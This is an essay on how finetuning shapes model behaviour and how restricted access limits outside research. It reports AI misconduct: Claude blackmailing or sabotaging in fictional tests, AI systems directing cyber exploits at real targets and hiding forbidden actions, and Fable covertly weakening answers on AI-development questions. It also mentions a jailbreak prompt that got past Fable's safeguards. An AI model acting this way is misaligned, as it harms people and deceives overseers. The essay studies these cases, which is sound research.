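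The SFT loss may explain why plain practice did so little. It counts every token equally, and in one published response from the first version, Claude mostly summarises the situation and its competing goals, and rejects sabotage in a single sentence. Only a small part of the training on this response therefore concerns why sabotage is wrong, whereas in the advice examples the whole answer is about the dilemma. Claude had also written the first version's responses itself and already behaved well 78% of the time, so the sentences about ethics were probably already quite likely before training.

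Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The first two data sets support this well, because both contained only good behaviour in similar scenarios, and the result held with the same number of transcripts for each. The advice set is harder to interpret because, as a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and act. Misbehaviour was 19% without that step, so advice about dilemmas isn't enough by itself, but the rewriting could have changed the reasoning, the tone and the advice all at once.

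### Documents, stories and Claude's name

The team also tried training without demonstrations. They finetuned a base model on articles about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, all written by models, and then on ordinary chats. A large mixture of the articles and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories, if any, were about blackmail. Some stories described the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know whether such details were necessary or whether any story about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

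These results fit the idea that the model was learning what sort of character it is, as does the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour more firmly to the Claude character than to the model as a whole. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself.

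OpenAI tested a similar method in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* and found a much smaller effect. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. Whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs made no substantial difference on realistic chats and agent tasks.

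Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their training tasks were meant to make the model harmless. Training for maths or programming does nothing in particular to preserve a model's good character. The two companies also used different documents and models. A third result favours Anthropic's approach, though it also comes from Anthropic. According to the company's summary of *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), models that first learned the content of their behavioural guidelines generalised better from later alignment training.

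### How far is far

By seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, models were also misbehaving outside fictional tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to explain such behaviour and to predict how training will affect their alignment.

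These incidents are consistent with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues found poor transfer from practice scenarios to the wider audit, and they warned that their tests cover a limited set of failures. Advice about a power grid and a fictional blackmail plot differ greatly in format, but both present a recognisable moral dilemma. An agent that has spent hours trying to get into a computer system may not encounter anything that looks like a moral dilemma.

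Transfer can be good when researchers know exactly what they want to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods that 28 experienced researchers had developed in up to eight hours each. But these tests still measured the problems the methods were developed to fix. Changing a model's character is more ambitious, because it should also affect problems that nobody has listed yet.

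### Reasons, breadth or character

Showing reasons clearly helped Claude, but generalisation doesn't always require them. The insecure code included no argument for malice, yet training on it still changed answers about money and politics. The examples don't have to be broad either, since 6,000 pieces of bad advice about cars had a similar effect. Narrow data can also improve behaviour, as the 120 examples of secure code did for a model that had recently been well behaved.

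More of this comes from what the examples imply about the character behind them. Almost any character would refuse to sabotage a rival, including one that behaves well only because refusing is easy. Suppose a principled character refuses 99% of the time and Claude's usual character 78%. Each refusal then favours the principled character by a factor of only 1.27. In the earlier illustration, each piece of insecure code favoured the malicious programmer over the careful one by a factor of 90.

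An example of good conduct is more informative when it includes an explanation, because a character that refuses out of habit is less likely to give a thoughtful reason. An example is probably also more informative when the character behaves well despite pressure to be ruthless. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved training responses, and this reduced misbehaviour further.

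This account also predicts a larger effect than was observed. If each example favours the principled character by a factor of 1.27, twenty would together favour it by a factor of more than 100, yet ten thousand had only a modest effect on Claude. Training differs from weighing evidence about characters because the model can also lower its loss by learning a narrow rule for one kind of scenario, as the code-repair model did. Breadth may matter mainly because it makes such rules less useful. The 80 answers for GPT-3 ranged from housing policy to beauty, so no rule about a single topic would have fitted them all.

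No experiment has yet varied these three factors separately. One could use a fixed set of good decisions and vary one factor at a time: whether the response gives a reason, how many kinds of situation the set covers, and whether the character gives anything up by making the decision. Having people write some of the responses would also show whether human demonstrations convey character differently from Claude's, which none of the recent experiments on good conduct tested.

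## Restricted access, from Codex to the frontier models of 2026

People outside Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't have run most of the recent experiments on good conduct, because the experiments involved training the companies' own models or reading those models' internal activity. Betley and colleagues could finetune GPT-4o only because OpenAI sold finetuning as a service, which it is now closing. What outsiders can learn about finetuning depends on the access a company gives them to its models, and the company can change that access within days. OpenAI did so in March 2023 with Codex, its family of models for writing programs.

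### Three days' notice

*Deprecations*, OpenAI's record of retired models, dates the announcement of Codex's retirement to 20 March 2023 and the shutdown to 23 March. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that people used Codex for many purposes besides code. The model that mattered for research on finetuning was code-davinci-002. It was the base model of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so researchers needed it to compare those two models with their state before finetuning. OpenAI told customers to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was unsuitable for this comparison because it was a finetuned chat model.

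In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and thought the true number was higher. Their main point was that if a researcher repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a different result, nobody can tell without the old model whether the cause is the new model or a mistake in the original paper.

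OpenAI partly gave way. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. Logan Kilpatrick, who spoke for OpenAI, added that Codex had been a free, limited beta from the start. That is a fair answer to customers who had built products on Codex, but doesn't make the published results any easier to check. Kapoor and Narayanan also criticised the researcher programme, because OpenAI decided who counted as a researcher, didn't say how long applicants would wait, and offered access only "for a limited period of time".

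Code-davinci-002 stayed available longer than the first announcement suggested. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June, so the model was still running then. OpenAI's list of retired models includes it again among the base models, with a final shutdown on 4 January 2024. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists a July 2024 shutdown for customers who had already set it up on Microsoft's cloud. Approved researchers thus gained about nine months, which was long enough to finish a study but too short for others to check it years later.

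Some users objected more to the new format than to the new model. In *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the chat interface did the same job as plain text completion with less control. Another liked it because the fixed structure made it harder for hidden instructions to take over the prompt. A chat interface puts the markers of a chat template around whatever the user types, so users can't use it to see how a model would continue plain text without them. The moon-landing prompt was informative because GPT-3 received it without these markers.

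### What a study of finetuning needs

Researchers studying what finetuning changed need the base model for comparison, and often token probabilities too. One request to an interface that returns probabilities is enough to show that text-davinci-002 began its answer about bugs with "Yes" 38% of the time and with a noncommittal phrase 36% of the time. Someone who could only read the answers would need about 7,000 of them to be reasonably sure which opening was more likely.

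To find out why a model changed, researchers also need the training data. Without it, they can't tell whether people or another model wrote the responses, or whether the base model had already seen thousands of instructions. OpenAI's customers had access to its models but no record of how it had trained them, so many of them blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's behaviour. The model version also has to stay fixed long enough for others to repeat the work.

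This is roughly what each kind of access provides:

| Access | Base model | Token probabilities | Training data | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat website | No | No | No | No |
| Paid interface with probabilities | Rarely | For the likeliest tokens | No | Until the company retires it |
| Research programme | If the company includes it | If the company includes them | Seldom | While the programme lasts |
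| Open weights | Often | For every token | Seldom | Yes |
| Open weights and published data, as with Olmo 3 | Yes | For every token | Yes | Yes |

The second row has become worse since 2023. OpenAI closed its original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and replaced them with two other base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002. It scheduled both to close on 28 September 2026 and suggests small chat models as replacements. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* relied on davinci-002.

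OpenAI is also ending finetuning through its interface. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. On 14 January it will shut down GPT-4o and every finetuned version of it. Researchers outside OpenAI will then be unable to repeat the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, which gave its best-known results, but they can still run it on open-weight models.

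### Changes under the same name

A company can also change a model without withdrawing it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The March version was right 97.6% of the time when asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

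Kapoor and Narayanan objected that changed behaviour isn't the same as lost ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that couldn't do the task would get full marks if it called every number prime and none if it called every number composite. The programs written by the June version were often fine, but it had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running when copied out whole.

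The objection was right about the programs but only partly right about the primes. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. A model that always gives the same answer would score about 50% on a balanced set, so the March version must have had some ability to tell primes from composites. The researchers traced part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. That is a change in how it followed instructions, and a different prompt might have restored the old performance. Outsiders couldn't explain the fall any further because they didn't know what training had happened between March and June.

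Dated versions, which stay the same until the company retires them, solve some of this. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep them for only three months, and Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that there was almost no prospect of reproducible research on the newer models. This was too pessimistic, because OpenAI kept the March version of GPT-4 available to existing users until 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June version to close that October. Those users could therefore repeat the comparison between the two versions for almost three years.

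OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal reasons require less. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, so OpenAI could still withdraw a free beta like Codex at short notice. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the general minimum.

Retiring a model also affects benchmarks that use it as a judge. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo, whose last version OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026. The baseline responses still exist, but new scores will have to come from a different judge, so they won't be comparable with the published ones.

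Using a fixed version of a model doesn't guarantee the same answer each time. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (2023) points out that hosted models can give different outputs even when the user has turned off every source of randomness they can control. It also warns that a company's website and its programming interface may not serve the same model.

### The case for keeping control

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) makes the general argument for restriction. A developer can never get a model's weights back after publishing them, but it can let people use the model on its own servers without letting them copy or alter it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that the developer can then monitor requests, limit their number, check who its users are and block any of them at any time. The developer has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer, and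 the owner of that copy can also finetune it to do what the developer trained it to refuse.

*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the security think tank IST, came to a similar conclusion after six months of working-group meetings, interviews and a survey. It judged that the risk of malicious use rises with access, while the risk of reinforcing social bias goes up and down with no clear trend. These are expert judgments rather than measurements of harm, but the first is hard to dispute, because a person with the weights can do everything a customer can do and more.

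Control also lets a company repair faults. In June 2026, Anthropic learned of a way around the safeguards of one of its models. Within three weeks, it had trained a new classifier, a small program that screens requests, and put it in front of the model for every user. If people had been running their own copies, most would have had no reason to install it. Restricting who gets a model first can also give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that a small group of organisations got its strongest models early so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar models.

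Monitoring reduces customers' privacy, and Solaiman and colleagues mention both this and surveillance as risks of any monitored interface. Anthropic began to require that it keep customers' data for 30 days when they use its strongest models. It has since developed a system in which large customers store the data themselves.

The safety argument supports running the model on the company's servers, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding token probabilities, an old base model or a list of training sources from a known researcher. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, observe that companies could in theory offer far more through their interfaces, but that worries about intellectual property, competition and revenue give them reason not to. Some of these worries overlap with safety, because copying a closed model through its outputs can produce a capable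 model with no safeguards as well as a rival product.

### What queries can't show

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts, which shows them just the model's responses to those prompts. With access to the weights, an auditor can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause harm, look for the internal causes of a behaviour, and finetune the model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. Documents about the training data show the auditor where to look. The paper says companies could give auditors this access without publishing everything, by having them work under legal agreements, on the company's premises or through a secure connection.

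OpenAI gave Wang and colleagues access to the internal activity of its misaligned GPT-4o models, so they could see the "toxic persona" feature become more active before any misalignment appeared in the models' answers. An outside auditor who could only chat with the models would have passed them at that stage.

Miller and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at what researchers do with weights when they have them. They picked eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned them. They found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights (242 without duplicates). These are the shares that did each kind of work, and many papers did more than one:

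| Use | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Finetuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

For comparison, they reviewed 137 papers that used closed models, nearly all of which relied on prompting alone. Finetuning through an interface was so rare that they had to search for it separately, and that search found eight papers, all on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. They consider most such work scientifically weak because the company reveals little or nothing about what its finetuning service does to the model.

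The contrast partly reflects how they chose the papers. They left out every paper that merely prompted an open model, so the sample can't show what share of all research needs weights. It does show that two thirds of the research that needs weights is finetuning. For example, researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton developed a simpler method of preference training and tested it on two open models. No commercial interface would have let them change the training method.

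The same review contains evidence for caution. One team used the weights of an open image-reading model to design pictures that controlled its output, with a success rate above 80%. Such pictures could make a model spread malware or reveal private information. The attack is useful to know about, but access to the weights made it possible to carry out as well as to study.

### Nineteen days without Fable

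On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two strongest models. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable users had no time to prepare, unlike Codex users, who had three days.

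Researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that got past Fable's safeguards. The prompt led the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow problem that didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every model it had tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the order did very little to keep this capability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check.

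Anthropic didn't dispute that a government should be able to block dangerous releases, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. It said the letter contained no details of the security concern. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable returned on 1 July, after nineteen days.

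Fable came back with the new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A researcher who started testing it on coding tasks in its first three days and finished in July would have tested two different services under the same name. Access to the strongest models now depends on government decisions as well as company ones. In the same summer, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

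### One model under two names

Fable and Mythos have always been the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers Mythos 5.2, the current version, only to organisations that pass either a check for cybersecurity teams or one for life scientists. Everybody else gets Fable. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that when someone asked Fable 5.1 for restricted help, such as writing an attack on a program or planning laboratory research in biology, a weaker Claude Opus model answered instead.

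On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two have identical weights, so the difference comes from the safeguards. A public benchmark score for Fable therefore measures a service made up of a model, several filters and sometimes a second model. A study would be wrong to attribute the whole score to finetuning.

Users can see when this happens, but Anthropic at first included a restriction in Fable 5 that they couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed it. When someone asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without saying so. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic.

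The figure could have been much higher for people asking about AI development. If their questions made up 1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, 3% of those questions would have been affected. A researcher who used Fable to write training code, or to write demonstrations for another model, couldn't have known which results to throw away.

Nathan Lambert, who had worked on open models at Ai2, called the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The frontier would still advance, he said, and the gap in power between insiders and outsiders would grow.

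Anthropic apologised within a day or so and made the restriction visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner. That is a real technical advantage, but it depends on users not knowing what they are getting, which makes the model useless for research. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, but it didn't. Neither of the two programmes for Mythos is for people who study language models.

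Measures against copying can also hinder research. Since Fable 5.1, new customers of Anthropic's API can't edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic added this restriction because people had used such edits to extract that reasoning. But changing one sentence and keeping the rest is also a standard way to find out what a model's answer depends on. People did much the same with text-davinci-002 when they altered a few words in the middle of its answers.

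Restrictions also create demand for unofficial resellers, who offer a well-known model to people who can't get it directly or want it for less. A reseller can pass requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference, and buyers will find this hard to notice from the text alone. Researchers who use such a service could report results for a model they never tested.

Buyers can detect a swap if they have the real model to compare with. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial services for Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that the outputs of eleven didn't match. These were ordinary hosting companies, and some had probably just compressed the model to save money. With a closed model, the only reference is the official service, which the reseller's customers often can't reach.

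### What open models can replace

Developers gain the most from restricted access, since it protects their business and lets them correct their mistakes. The public gains when a company stops an attack or fixes a fault, and vetted security teams gain a head start. Researchers lose, some more than others. In September 2026, a US security company could apply for access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic still limited to US organisations. A linguist in Nairobi who wants to study how finetuning changed a model's Swahili has no programme to apply to, and would have no base model for comparison even if Anthropic gave them access.

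Open weights help such people most, but they may not be able to run a model they are allowed to download. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, even when compressed, needs at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Most of the models in the CSET review had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could run on one processor or a small cluster. None of them came with published pretraining data, so researchers could examine every parameter and still not know whether a behaviour came from ordinary web pages or from another model's outputs.

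Olmo 3 fills that gap because anyone can compare its training stages, search its training text and repeat its finetuning with one thing changed. No company can withdraw the copies people already have. The results on lost variety depended on this access, and so would the proposed test of which training stage causes over-editing. A fully open model of this size is usually better than a stronger closed one for studying how finetuning works in general.

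Olmo 3 isn't fully independent of closed models. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the responses used to train the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly. Those responses will stay public, but access to GPT-4.1 ends on 14 January 2027. After that, researchers can't use it to generate a second response to each prompt, which would be the obvious way to test whether training on one response per prompt is what makes a model's output less varied.

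Olmo 3 also can't stand in for a much larger model. The effect of demonstrations can change with model size, as it did for FLAN and for the 80 answers about values. Claude models have broken into real systems after hours of work, which a 32-billion-parameter model may not be able to do at all. Finding out which part of their training led to this requires studying those models, and at present only their developers and the few outsiders they let in can do so.
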